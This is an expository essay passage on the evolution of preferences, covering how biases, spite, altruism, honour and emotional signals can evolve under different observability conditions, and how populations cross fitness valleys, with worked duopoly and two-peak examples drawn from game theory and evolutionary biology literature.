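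The theorem also requires that actions vary continuously, that payoffs be smooth, and that the equilibrium not be at an extreme point of the range of possible actions, because a slight bias may not move an agent away from such a point. Every degree of bias must be present in the population at the start, even if only rarely. Most importantly, agents must know each other's preferences.

Games with only a few possible actions do not fit these conditions. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (Halpern, Heller and Winter, 2023) discusses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 10 if both cooperate, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 11. A liking for cooperation worth half a point would not change behavior, since defecting would still be more attractive. If both players instead treat all payoffs of 10 or more as equally good, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, and neither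 player could gain by adopting finer preferences, because the other would respond by defecting. A bias can therefore be advantageous in such games, but a small one may have no effect. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) likewise finds that concern for others can evolve and produce cooperation in games with two players and two strategies, if the players have perfect information.

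Games with many equilibria are a more serious difficulty. In an infinitely repeated game, for example, a slight bias could be followed by any of many patterns of play, some good for the biased agent and some bad. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), which models the share of conditional cooperators in a population, states that the direction of evolution is indeterminate when different equilibria favour different types.

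### When each step helps its bearer and everyone ends up worse off

So far only firm 1 has had a bias. If mutation can change the bias of any firm, the fitness landscape shifts as the population evolves, because each firm's best bias depends on the biases of its rivals. When the rival has bias θ, a firm with bias τ earns

(1 + 2τ − θ)(1 − τ − θ)/9

The table shows a large population in which everyone starts unbiased and each successful mutation adds 0.05 to the bias. While a mutant is rare, nearly all its opponents have the population's usual bias.

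| Bias of the population | Profit of an ordinary firm | Profit of a rare mutant with 0.05 more bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1111 | 0.1161 |
| 0.05 | 0.1050 | 0.1086 |
| 0.10 | 0.0978 | 0.1000 |
| 0.15 | 0.0894 | 0.0903 |
| 0.20 | 0.0800 | 0.0794 |

Incremental adaptation works here in the sense that selection favours each of the first four mutations when it appears, but each one lowers average fitness once it has spread. The process stops at a bias of 1/5, where every firm produces 0.4 and earns 0.08, which is 28 per cent less than at the start.

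The outcome also depends on which biases mutation supplies. Suppose the firms vary in how much they care about each other's profits rather than in how much they like output. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, give a formula for such cases. In the duopoly it implies mild spite, with each firm counting a third of its rival's profit as a loss to itself. Each firm then produces 0.375 and earns about 0.094. Spite therefore lowers profits less than a love of output does, although selection favours both for the same reason.

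Biases do not always make a population worse off. Alger describes two people fishing in the same lake, where each one's effort reduces what the other can catch. If one person's effort is x and the other's is y, the first has fitness

(10 − y/2)x − x²

Two people who fish and care only about their own fitness each choose an effort of 4 and have a fitness of 16. If one of them is spiteful, and subtracts half the other's fitness from their own when choosing how hard to fish, that person's effort rises to 4.52 and the other responds by cutting back to 3.87. The spiteful person's fitness rises to 16.02, while the other's falls to 14.98. With a weight of one fifth, the spiteful person's fitness would be 16.07, so the smaller mutation brings more than twice the gain. Evolution also settles at a weight of one fifth, by which point everyone's fitness has fallen to 15.63.

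If the minus sign in front of y/2 is changed to a plus, each person's effort makes the other's more productive, as in a team. Someone who visibly cares about a partner works harder, and the partner responds by working harder too. Selection then favours altruism, which settles at a weight of one third on the other's fitness. Everyone's fitness rises from 44.4 to 46.9.

Actions are strategic substitutes when more effort by one side makes extra effort less worthwhile for the other, and strategic complements when it makes extra effort more worthwhile. With preferences like these, evolution favours spite when actions are substitutes and altruism when they are complements. Alger points out that researchers could test this by measuring whether people who mostly compete over resources are more willing to accept harm to themselves in order to harm others than people who mostly work in teams.

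### Hidden preferences

All these gains depend on agents being able to observe each other's preferences. In 2001 Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, and separately Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo, showed that the gains disappear when preferences are hidden and opponents meet at random in a large population. Opponents then treat an agent with a rare bias like everyone else, so the bias can only worsen the agent's own choices, as in the hidden column of the first table. Ely and Yilankaya, with Eddie Dekel, later confirmed the importance of observability in a more general model. Larry Samuelson argued in 2001 that only a model in which observability itself evolves could answer this objection.

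The objection is strong because agents often have a reason to hide or fake their preferences. A firm would ideally appear to want market share while secretly maximising profit. If anyone could fake a preference without giving anything up, rivals would learn to ignore apparent preferences, and a real bias would bring no benefit.

Observability does not have to be complete, however. In their working paper, Heifetz and colleagues consider firms that see each other's preferences in some encounters but not in others. The duopoly is at the edge of the range of markets they cover, but the same calculation works for it. If preferences are hidden in a share ρ of encounters, the population settles at a bias of

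2(1 − ρ)/(10 − ρ)

This is 0.2 when preferences are always visible, 0.105 when they are hidden half the time, and 0.022 when they are hidden nine times out of ten. A small enough bias raises profit as long as rivals sometimes see it, because the benefit is still proportional to the bias and the cost to its square. But if rivals see the bias in only one encounter in 100, the best bias against unbiased rivals raises profit by only about 0.001 per cent, which chance would outweigh in all but very large populations.

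Heifetz and colleagues also let firms observe each other's bias with some error in every encounter. The biases survive as long as the error has a fixed maximum size. Heifetz and colleagues could not prove this for games in general, because games with such errors usually have many equilibria, so their result covers only an example with one equilibrium.

Seeing an opponent's preferences clearly but rarely can have effects that seeing them vaguely all the time does not. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that some equilibria stop being stable if agents can see an opponent's preferences with certainty, even very rarely. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that the same equilibria remain stable if the signal is almost uninformative, however often agents receive it. In the work of Halpern and colleagues, coarse preferences lead to cooperation only if the chance of observation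 is fairly high. When the chance is close to zero, they produce only ordinary Nash equilibria.

Frank's answer to the problem of faking was that some displays are hard to control. A blush after a lie is part of an automatic bodily reaction, and someone who could suppress such reactions might also respond more slowly to a predator. Heifetz and colleagues model this by letting an agent with bias τ display a different bias m, which reduces its payoff by c(τ − m)². In the duopoly with c = 1, the population settles at a true bias of 0.163 and a displayed bias of 0.204. With c = 0.1, the true bias falls to 0.062 while the displayed bias rises slightly, to 0.215. Everyone exaggerates, and rivals correctly allow for it. Some real bias survives because it reduces the penalty for exaggerating.

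Opponents may also respond to what an agent does without knowing anything about its preferences. Biologists such as John McNamara have studied pairs of animals that repeatedly adjust their effort to each other's last move until they settle on a stable pair of efforts. Alger shows that an altruist in the public-goods models follows a rule of the same form. In the duopoly, suppose firm 1 has a bias of 0.1 and each firm responds to the other's previous quantity. In the first round firm 2 still produces 1/3, and firm 1 earns 0.1086, slightly less than an unbiased firm would. In the second round firm 2 responds to the extra output by cutting back, so firm 1 earns 0.1182, and its profit then settles at 0.12. A bias could plausibly take effect this way among animals with no insight into other minds, but only if the rival adjusts. If firm 2 kept producing 1/3, the bias would only reduce firm 1's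 profit.

The same issue arises when agents inherit mistaken beliefs instead of unusual tastes. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) extends the indirect approach to agents who learn from experience but interpret it through an inherited, possibly wrong model of the world. If agents cannot tell which model an opponent has, the results can change a lot, because those with either model then face the same mixture of opponents.

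### Meeting others of the same kind

Even completely hidden preferences can evolve away from selfishness if similar agents tend to meet. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, assume that nobody can see anyone's preferences but that matching is assortative, meaning that a mutant is more likely than others to meet another mutant. This happens when relatives live close together, for example, since they often carry the same mutation. The preference that evolves is a weighted average of two goals:

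(1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × the payoff if everyone did the same

The first goal is ordinary self-interest, and the second resembles Kant's rule of acting as one would want everyone to act. Alger and Weibull find that the stable weight κ equals the index of assortativity, which is roughly the chance that a rare mutant meets another of its kind.

In the duopoly, this preference leads each firm to produce 1/(3 + κ). With random matching, κ is zero and each firm produces the usual 1/3. If κ is one half, each produces 0.286 and earns 0.1224, more than each would earn if both were unbiased. This bias toward producing less is profitable because the opponent is often limiting its output too. When rivals can see each other's preferences, the opposite bias evolves, because a firm visibly inclined to produce more leads its opponents to produce less.

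Small steps also work here. Suppose a quarter of a mutant firm's encounters are with other mutants, and each mutant produces 0.01 less than an ordinary firm. The mutant loses a second-order amount of profit when it meets an ordinary firm but gains a first-order amount when it meets another mutant, so its average profit rises from 0.1111 to 0.1118.

Alger and Weibull (2019) conclude in their review, *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, that evolution favours purely selfish preferences only if preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed. Few animals live in such populations, since offspring often stay near their parents and neighbours interact repeatedly. But the review does not show how large the departures from selfishness should be. Their size depends on how often relatives meet and how much animals can learn about each other, which both vary between species.

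### Stability against nearby preferences and against all preferences

A preference is locally stable if it resists every mutant whose preference differs only slightly from it, and globally stable if it resists every possible mutant. A population that changes in small steps will stop at a locally stable preference, but a hopeful monster, a mutant with a very different preference, could still invade unless the preference is also globally stable.

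When firms can see each other's preferences, having no bias is not even locally stable, because firms with a slight liking for output can invade. A bias of 1/5 replaces it, and no other strength of liking for output, large or small, does better against a population with this bias.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya allowed agents to have any utility function in games with a limited number of actions, and found that every stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no common strategy would give everyone a higher payoff. This is because mutants can invade an inefficient population by behaving like everyone else towards ordinary agents but cooperating with one another, which economists call the secret handshake.

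The duopoly shows how the handshake works. In a population with a bias of 1/5, every firm produces 0.4 and earns 0.08. Suppose a new type of firm also produces 0.4 against ordinary firms, but produces only 1/4 when it recognises a firm of its own type. It earns 0.08 against ordinary firms and 0.125 against its own type, so its average profit is higher than theirs. Even a firm that cared about nothing could behave this way, because it would be equally satisfied with any quantity.

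The new type spreads slowly at first because its members seldom meet. A single mutant has no advantage, and when the type makes up 1 per cent of the population, its average profit is 0.08045, an advantage of about 0.6 per cent. Its members also need a signal they can already recognise. A population that can only strengthen or weaken its existing liking for output would never discover the handshake and would stay at 1/5.

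The theorem of Heifetz and colleagues is about leaving the unbiased state and does not show where a population will go. In a companion paper, *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, they study how the whole distribution of preferences changes over time and which types remain in the end. For the linear market, they find that a single bias remains, but this result covers only firms whose preferences differ in one fixed way.

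### The cost of flexible behaviour

A visible bias helps a player only against opponents who respond to it. DiGiovanni and colleagues, at the Center on Long-Term Risk, ask what happens if some agents stick to one action and everyone knows it. In a population of firms with a bias of 1/5, a firm that always produced a quantity of 0.4 would do as well as the biased firms. With such agents present, preferences such as altruism and spite are no longer the only stable outcome in the games they study.

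Working out an opponent's likely response takes more brainpower than repeating a fixed action, so DiGiovanni and colleagues subtract a penalty for complexity from each agent's fitness. In a single game, agents with fixed actions then replace the more flexible ones. Agents can't influence opponents whose actions are fixed, so the only stable action is the ordinary Nash equilibrium of unbiased agents. In the duopoly, each firm would produce 1/3. The penalty also keeps out the secret handshake, because recognising one's own type and treating it differently requires a more complicated strategy than always doing the same thing.

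The result changes when agents play many different games. An agent with fixed actions needs a separate action for each game, while an agent with a general concern for others can apply that concern in all of them. Samuelson and Swinkels made a similar point about the liking for steak. In simulations by DiGiovanni and colleagues, populations returned to flexible agents with altruistic or spiteful preferences when the penalty for each game-specific rule was large enough.

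This defence of the indirect approach is reasonable, but it depends on the size of the costs, which DiGiovanni and colleagues assume rather than measure. They also assume that agents know each other's preferences, which they acknowledge is a substantial assumption because agents often gain from deception. The strength of the altruism or spite that evolves depends on the mixture of games. An animal that competes for fish in one season and hunts in a team in the next would carry the same attitude into both, so it could be too generous when fishing and too selfish when hunting.

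## When small changes bring no gain, and how evolution gets past the gap

Each small step described so far raised fitness a little. In a fitness valley, a small change lowers fitness, and on a flat stretch it makes no difference. Some traits help only once others can recognise them, so their first bearer gains nothing, however large the change.

### A liking with two peaks

Samuelson and Swinkels's condition (3), that options which look better to the agent are on average at least as good, rules out valleys. The following invented liking breaks the condition. At strength y, the slope of its fitness landscape is

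−(y − 0.1)(y − 0.3)(y − 0.8)

Fitness rises until y reaches 0.1, falls until 0.3, rises again until 0.8 and then falls for good. If an animal without the liking has a fitness of 1, adding up the slopes gives a fitness of

1 + 0.024y − 0.175y² + 0.4y³ − 0.25y⁴

| Strength of the liking, y | Fitness |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 |
| 0.1 (lower peak) | 1.0010 |
| 0.2 | 1.0006 |
| 0.3 (bottom of the valley) | 1.0002 |
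| 0.4 | 1.0008 |
| 0.5 | 1.0026 |
| 0.8 (higher peak) | 1.0096 |

The lower peak could be a scavenger's mild liking for meat, and the higher peak a hunter's strong liking. A population that starts with a liking below 0.3 moves to 0.1 in small steps and stays there, although a liking of 0.8 would raise its fitness by almost 0.9 per cent.

From y = 0.1, a mutation has to strengthen the liking by more than about 0.32 to help, because fitness does not regain its old level until y reaches 0.417. A hopeful monster would only have to cross the valley, because small steps can take a population from the far side up to the higher peak.

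How often this happens depends on how common large mutations are. If mutations change the liking by normally distributed amounts with a standard deviation of 0.1, about one in 1,300 is large enough to help. With a standard deviation of 0.05, only about one in nine billion is. A mutant that barely clears the valley is also likely to disappear by chance, because its advantage over the old type is so small (only about 0.004 per cent at y = 0.42, for example).

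### Honour and the stranded traveller

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a traveller stranded in the desert. A passing driver will take him to town for a reward, but he can pay only after they arrive. By then he has what he wanted, and a purely selfish traveller would keep his money. If the driver can tell that he won't pay, she leaves him behind. Philosophers call this case Parfit's hitchhiker.

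Suppose rescue is worth 10 units of fitness and the driver always asks for 2. The traveller inherits a concern for honour, h, which is how much he dislikes breaking a promise. Once in town, he pays if h is greater than the price, and the driver can see in advance whether he will. The driver therefore leaves a traveller in the desert with no gain if his h is below 2, and rescues him for a net gain of 8 if it is above 2. Mutations that raise h from 0 to 0.5 or 1.5 have no effect on fitness, so selection cannot favour them.

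Now suppose that drivers ask for different prices, spread evenly between 0 and 4. A traveller with a weak concern for honour gets a lift whenever the price is low enough for him to keep his word. For h up to 4, his average gain is

(10h − h²/2)/4

| Concern for honour, h | Gain when the price is always 2 | Average gain when prices vary from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.4 |
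| 3 | 8 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 |

When prices vary, the flat stretch becomes a slope that rises from the start. Camouflage works the same way. When Gould asked what good it could do an insect to look 5 per cent like dung, Dawkins answered that predators see insects in dim light, at a distance and out of the corner of an eye, so even a slight resemblance saves some of them. Many apparent thresholds probably disappear in this way, because the situations animals face usually vary.

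Varied prices help only if drivers can recognise honour. If drivers cannot, but pick up everyone anyway, an honourable traveller sometimes pays when a selfish one would not, and loses h²/8 on average. This loss is second-order in h, so, as with the visible biases of firms, a weak concern for honour can bring a net gain even if drivers recognise it only occasionally.

### Inherited values or a different way of deciding

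So far the traveller has paid because he values keeping his word. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, argues that selection could instead produce this behaviour by changing how agents make decisions. In its version, the rescuer is a perfect predictor called Omega, who wants one cent in return and never speaks to the traveller. Omega saves only people who would pay after being rescued, including those who would pay even though they see that it no longer benefits them. The post calls such situations Parfitian filters.

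The post compares two explanations of why a survivor pays Omega. He may care about Omega's welfare, or he may care only about himself but use a decision procedure that counts benefits his choice does not cause, such as his rescue. Omega rescued him because he was disposed to pay, even though the payment comes later. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, but the post favours the second because it does not assume that the survivor values Omega for its own sake.

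The post applies the same reasoning to parents, with natural selection in place of Omega, since people exist only because their ancestors cared for their children. A parent with a selfish utility function and the right decision procedure could therefore behave lovingly. The post says this does not make parental love fake. It proposes, borrowing from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, that moral feelings are how people experience benefits of this kind. That would explain why people often insist that an act is wrong even when they cannot name any harm it will do.

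The first critic to reply objected to drawing lessons about evolution from thought experiments about all-knowing beings in deserts. The critic argued that natural selection gave people a roughly rational way of deciding, then adjusted what they value, and also gave them body language that makes them bad liars. On this view, ordinary decision theory covers both the hitchhiker's payment and parental care. The driver judges from the hitchhiker's manner that he means his promise to pay, and the hitchhiker pays because breaking the promise would feel worse than losing the money. Parents care for their children because they value their children's welfare.

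Other commenters doubted that people maximise utility at all. One argued that people mostly try to keep their feelings within tolerable limits, and that their preferences often do not rank every pair of options.

The critic's account fits incremental adaptation better. If prices vary and drivers can read faces, selection can strengthen a dislike of breaking promises a little at a time. The post describes no similar series of steps towards its decision procedure. It argues that its explanation needs fewer assumptions, but a mind that is simple to describe may still be hard to reach by mutation. But a dislike of breaking promises does not explain why anyone would pay Omega, because the traveller never made a promise. The critic would have to add something like gratitude, and perhaps another value for each new case, which would make one general procedure more attractive.

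### Traits that others must learn to recognise

Robert Frank developed the idea of visible emotions most fully in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Someone with a conscience feels guilty about cheating, so they keep agreements even when nobody would find out. A conscience alone is a disadvantage. But if guilt and sympathy show in a person's face and voice, honest people can choose one another as partners and leave cheats to deal with other cheats.

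Suppose two honest partners get 4 each and two cheats get 2 each. When a cheat meets an honest person, the cheat gets 6 and the honest person gets nothing. Honest people can give up 1 to study possible partners carefully, which guarantees them an honest partner and leaves them with 3. If more than three quarters of the population is honest, honest people do better by trusting everyone, and cheats then prosper. If fewer are honest, checking is worthwhile and honest people do better than cheats. The population therefore settles at about three quarters honest. Frank likewise expected honest people and cheats to coexist.

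There is some evidence that people can recognise honesty. In 1993 Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan let strangers talk for half an hour before playing a game in which each could secretly cheat the others. Players whose partners expected them to cheat cheated about twice as often as players in general. This shows only that people today can read one another to some extent, and doesn't explain how the ability began.

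It is hard for blushing to get started as a signal because a blush is useless until others know what it means, and they can't learn that until people blush. Frank's answer comes from the ethologist Niko Tinbergen, who argued that signals usually start as something else. For example, a dog about to bite draws back its lips to keep them clear of its teeth. Other dogs that notice this can retreat in time, so selection favours noticing. Once they retreat, showing the teeth is useful even without a bite, and selection can exaggerate the display. Similarly, strong emotion may have changed people's breathing and blood flow for bodily reasons long before anyone used these changes to judge character.

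Arthur Robson's *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games* (1990) introduced the secret handshake, in which a signal with no earlier use lets cooperative firms invade a duopoly population. Suppose two people who hunt a stag together get 2 each, anyone who hunts hares gets 1, and someone who hunts a stag alone gets nothing. If everyone else hunts hares, a mutant who always hunts stags gets nothing. Such mutants do better than hare hunters only if they make up more than half of the population.

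Robson's mutant instead has a new signal and hunts stags only with others who show it. Its payoff is 1 with ordinary people and 2 with its own kind, so if its kind makes up a share x of the population, its average payoff is 1 + x. As in the duopoly, a single mutant gains nothing, but selection favours the type as soon as chance makes it slightly more common.

The stag hunters are then safe, because nobody gains by hunting hares while a partner hunts stags. But if the game rewards cheating, as a prisoner's dilemma does, another mutant can show the signal and cheat everyone who trusts it. Cooperation then breaks down until a new signal appears. Frank's emotional signals are less vulnerable because they are hard to fake.

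The handshake needs both a signal and a response, which may have to come from separate mutations. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) calculates how much this can slow evolution. Suppose gene B gives a 5 per cent advantage to animals that also carry gene A and does nothing for others. If only 1 per cent of the population carries A, B helps only one in 100 of its carriers, so its average advantage is 0.05 per cent and its chance of fixation is about 0.1 per cent. If everyone carried A, that chance would be 10 per cent.

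This assumes that animals with B are no more likely than others to carry A. If the genes lie close together on a chromosome and so tend to be inherited together, B can do much better. In Yudkowsky's example, A is also useful by itself and will usually have spread before B begins to. A gene with a 3 per cent advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, so he expects complex adaptations to evolve very slowly, one gene after another.

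An adaptation that needs several parts can sometimes evolve if the first part does no harm. In *Regulatory mechanism predates the evolution of self-organizing capacity in simulated ant-like robots*, simulated robots could evolve to follow chemical trails and to regulate how they did so. Robots that followed trails without regulation overcrowded them, and their swarms did worse than swarms that ignored the trails. A regulating trait had no effect on robots that did not yet follow trails, so it tended to evolve first, and trail following was then useful as soon as it appeared. Similarly, a harmless signal could become fairly common by chance, so the first animal to respond to it would already have partners.

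### Crossing a valley without a large mutation

In the two-peak example, two mutations that each strengthen the liking by 0.2 can together take an animal across the valley, which neither can do alone. The first takes an animal from 0.1 to the bottom of the valley and lowers its fitness by about 0.08 per cent. The second takes it to 0.5, where its fitness is about 0.16 per cent higher than at the start.

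*Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes* (2019) distinguishes several ways across a fitness valley, depending on population size. In a small population, a harmful mutation can by chance spread to every member (reach fixation), and the population then continues evolving from a lower fitness. This is realistic only if the population size multiplied by the loss of fitness is around 1 or less, which in this example means a population of roughly 1,250 animals or fewer. In a population of 1,000, the first mutation is about 40 per cent as likely to reach fixation as a harmless one. In a population of 10,000, its chance of fixation is about one in 5.5 billion.

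In larger populations, the second mutation usually has to appear while the first is still rare. Ochs and Desai (2015), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, give a formula for organisms that reproduce without sex, and its logic is easy to follow with the numbers above:

- A line of animals with the first mutation slowly dies out, but on average it includes about 1,250 animals before it does (1 divided by the fitness loss of 0.0008).
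- If one birth in 100,000 brings the second mutation, the line has about a 1 in 80 chance of producing it.
- An animal with both mutations has an advantage of 0.16 per cent, and so about a 0.32 per cent chance of taking over the population.

Multiplying these figures gives each first mutation about one chance in 25,000 of leading across the valley. If the first mutation is as rare as the second, a population of 50,000 would take about 50,000 generations on average to cross. Geneticists call this stochastic tunnelling, because the population crosses the valley although most of its members never enter it.

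A population may find an easier improvement before it crosses a fitness valley. Ochs and Desai modelled competition between a simple helpful mutation and a pair of mutations that leads through a valley to a better type. In their model, once either improvement takes over, the population can no longer reach the other. Suppose the simple mutation raises fitness by 5 per cent, while the pair raises it by 10 per cent but the first of the pair alone lowers it by 1 per cent. In a population of about 1,000, if each mutation occurs once in 100,000 births, the simple one takes over roughly 500 times out of 501.

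They found that valley crossing is least likely in populations of intermediate size. Small populations can drift into the valley, and very large ones contain so many animals with the first mutation that the second soon appears. Populations in between tend to evolve the immediate improvement even if it leads to a dead end. Simulations with 1,000 trials per combination of settings matched this pattern.

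Sex mixes the genes of two parents, which can bring together mutations from different individuals or separate a useful pair that has already formed (Weissman, Feldman and Fisher, 2010, *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*). The estimate of 50,000 generations could therefore be much too high or too low for animals that mate.

Dividing a population into partly isolated groups can also speed up the crossing. *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (Bitbol and Schwab, 2014) shows this for asexual organisms. One group may drift through the valley, and its improved members may then migrate to the others. The benefit is large only if each group is small enough for harmful mutations to spread through the whole group by chance. In the two-peak example, splitting the 50,000 animals in half would achieve little, because each half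 would still be far too large for that to happen.

### Neutral changes and ways around a valley

Chance can also carry a population across a flat stretch, though slowly. In the case of the hitchhiker who always faces a price of 2, suppose each mutation raises or lowers his concern for honour by 0.1. Twenty steps in the right direction would be enough, but because steps go in both directions, it takes about 400 on average. Neutral mutations spread through the whole population at the same rate at which they arise in a single gene copy. If that rate is one in 1,000 per generation, 400 steps would take around 400,000 generations.

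The biologist Andreas Wagner argues that harmless changes do much more than this, because they bring new improvements within reach. In *How Does Evolution Escape Local Maxima?*, Robin Hanson explains Wagner's model of bacterial chemistry. A bacterium's genotype is the set of chemical reactions it can carry out, and its phenotype is the set of carbon sources it can live on. There are far more possible sets of reactions than sets of carbon sources, so a bacterium can gain or lose many reactions without changing what it can live on. These changes link huge numbers of genotypes into a neutral network. A population that spreads through the network comes within one mutation of many other phenotypes, so it has no wide valley to cross.

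Wagner found the same in simulated electronic circuits with four inputs and four outputs. Circuits with 16 logic gates evolved easily, but circuits with four gates did not, although four are enough to produce every possible pattern of outputs. The extra gates made room for harmless changes.

Hanson doubts that living things could keep so much spare machinery. If each unused gate or enzyme reduces fitness, selection should remove it and destroy the network. Wagner answers that parts useless in one environment are necessary in another. More than 60 per cent of the reactions in *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, are inactive when it lives on glucose alone, but it can live on more than 80 carbon sources. Hanson is not convinced, because selection would still remove parts that are useless in every environment a population meets, even if they might be valuable later.

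Utility functions probably have neutral networks too. An animal that courts only because courtship leads to sex may make the same choices as one that also likes courtship for its own sake. While they do, selection favours neither, and a population could drift from one utility function to the other. The difference could matter later if, for example, a mutation made the animals worse at seeing what courtship leads to, because those that like courtship for its own sake might still court. Nobody has mapped such a network for real preferences, and the added liking for courtship would reduce fitness if it sometimes led to bad choices.

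Real fitness landscapes also have many dimensions, and what looks like a valley along one dimension may have a way around it along another. Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, tested how much this helps in *E. coli*. They edited nine DNA letters in a gene that affects resistance to the antibiotic trimethoprim, and measured the fitness of 99.7 per cent of the 262,144 possible combinations by growing the bacteria in the drug.

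Most variants did not work. Papkou and colleagues went on to study the connected part of the landscape, where they found 514 peaks, of which 408 were less fit than the ordinary gene. Although most peaks were low, more than three quarters of simulated populations that moved only uphill reached one of the 74 highest. A typical high peak could be reached by uphill steps alone from 69 per cent of all starting points. These paths were short, averaging 6.65 steps compared with 6.06 on a landscape without obstacles.

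This result does not hold equally well on all landscapes. Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, repeated the analysis for six measured landscapes, including the one from *E. coli*. The chance of reaching one of the highest 14 per cent of peaks ranged from 32.4 to 96.9 per cent. Even on random landscapes it was about 25 per cent. Higher peaks were accessible from more starting points in every landscape they examined, but most populations would not necessarily reach one. Reaching the highest peak is much less likely than reaching one of the high ones.

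*The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape* describes a landscape with even more peaks for its size. Among 17,765 versions of a DNA site that helps switch bacterial genes off, 2,092 were peaks, and only 58 of those worked better than the natural version.

All these landscapes describe short stretches of DNA or protein, and no comparable map exists for any taste. But they show that a landscape with many peaks need not trap a population on a poor one. The two-peak liking is the worst case for getting trapped, because it has only one dimension. If an animal's displeasure at leaving food uneaten could also change, for example, there might be a path from the scavenger's taste to the hunter's on which every small step helps.

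### Changing conditions, noise and learning

A valley may also disappear temporarily. In the two-peak example, the steepest downward slope between the peaks is about −0.006. Suppose a long drought makes meat more valuable and adds 0.02 to the slope at every strength of liking. Fitness then rises all the way from 0.1 to 0.8, so a population can cross that range in small steps. When the drought ends, any population that has passed 0.3 will continue to the higher peak.

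To reverse this, conditions would have to push against the liking about five times as hard, because the climb to the higher peak has a maximum slope of 0.03. Mild changes in both directions can therefore carry a population from the lower peak to the higher one but not back. This result depends on the invented curve, and on a different one it might be easier to move from the higher peak to the lower. In 2007 Nadav Kashtan, Elad Noor and Uri Alon found that simulated circuits and other systems often evolved faster when their goals kept changing, especially when the goals had parts in common.

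Individual variation can have a similar effect without any change in the environment. Suppose accidents of development shift each animal's liking up or down from its inherited value, with a standard deviation of 0.12. An animal that inherits 0.2 may develop a liking of 0.1 or 0.4. Averaging fitness over these possibilities removes the valley, so the population can climb to a peak at about 0.75. The variation also lowers average fitness at the peak, because many animals there develop a liking that is too strong or too weak.

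*Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty* calls such effects phenotypic bridges and finds that they speed up valley crossing. *Fitness variation in isogenic populations leads to a novel evolutionary mechanism* simulates a related process, in which genetically identical individuals differ in fitness. Stable differences also made valley crossing easier, since some carriers of the harmful mutation did well for reasons unrelated to their genes.

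Learning can make small changes beneficial where they would otherwise bring no gain. In 1987 the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated organisms with 20 switches, which were useful only if all were set correctly. An organism with random inborn settings had about one chance in a million of getting them all right, and 19 correct settings were no better than none. They then left some switches open, so that each organism could make 1,000 attempts at setting them during its life.

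If ten switches are correct from birth and ten are open, there are 1,024 combinations to try, and random guessing finds the right one about 62 per cent of the time. With eleven correct from birth, there are only 512, and the chance rises to about 86 per cent. Each additional correct inborn setting now helps, because it makes learning faster. In the simulation, incorrect inborn settings died out, but many switches stayed open because organisms could learn the last few quickly.

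A taste could evolve in the same way. If some animals learn to like a nourishing food after a few meals, a mutation that gives them a slight inborn liking for it will save them time. But they must notice the food's benefit within their lifetime, so learning would not help much with tastes for nutrients that mainly lead to healthy births.

### Small and large mutations in the same simulation

Few studies compare small and large mutations in one model. *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments* (Mendívil-Carboni, Mazo and Dinis, 2026) does so for a trait that resembles an attitude to risk. In its simulations, conditions switch at random between good and harsh. Type A individuals multiply quickly in good conditions and die quickly in harsh ones, while type B individuals do both slowly. Each individual inherits a probability that its offspring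 will be type A. Producing both types is a form of bet-hedging, because at least some of the offspring are likely to suit the next conditions.

A population grows fastest on average if the probability of type A is about 0.8, but it is least likely to die out if the probability is close to zero. Populations limited to 100 individuals evolved a probability between these two values. Larger populations came closer to 0.8 because they were less likely to die out.

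In the main simulations, a mutation replaced the inherited probability with a random one. Mendívil-Carboni and colleagues repeated the work with incremental mutations, which typically changed the probability by about 0.1. They made these ten times as common to keep the overall effect of mutation comparable. Populations again settled between the safest strategy and the fastest-growing one, with larger populations closer to the fastest-growing one. But the result depended slightly more on where the population had started.

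Mendívil-Carboni and colleagues suggest that small steps make it harder to escape from unfavourable regions. Time may also be part of the explanation, because small populations often died out in these simulations and each new run began again from the same starting strategy. Moving from 0 to 0.8 in steps of about 0.1 takes at least eight successful mutations, while a single random mutation can cover the whole distance. A population that takes small steps will therefore spend more of its existence near its starting point, even if there is no valley to cross.

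## Compensating errors that block a full repair

Earlier adaptation can create a fitness valley. If a liking has evolved to compensate for a false belief, an animal that loses the belief but keeps the liking may do worse than before. Ely (2011), in *Kludged*, uses "kludge" to mean a change that compensates for a design flaw without removing it. In the model, kludges can accumulate and keep behaviour suboptimal forever, even though arbitrarily large innovations keep occurring.

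### Correcting a belief that a liking offsets

In the worked example based on Samuelson and Swinkels's model, the agent's belief about refusing is pure noise. The best liking, y = 1/3, raises its chance of success from 0.5 to 0.5247. If the agent correctly believed that refusing succeeds one time in three, it would need no liking, and its chance of success would be 5/9, or 0.5556.

Suppose a single mutation corrects the belief completely. The agent now knows that refusing is worth 1/3, but its liking still adds 1/3 to the appeal of accepting. Since p + 1/3 is always greater than 1/3, the agent always accepts and succeeds only half the time.

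| | Liking of 1/3 | No liking |
|---|---|---|
| Belief is pure noise | 0.5247 | 0.5 |
| Belief is correct | 0.5 | 0.5556 |

Losing the liking while keeping the noise has the same result. Losing either one alone lowers the chance of success by 4.7 per cent, while losing both raises it by 5.9 per cent.

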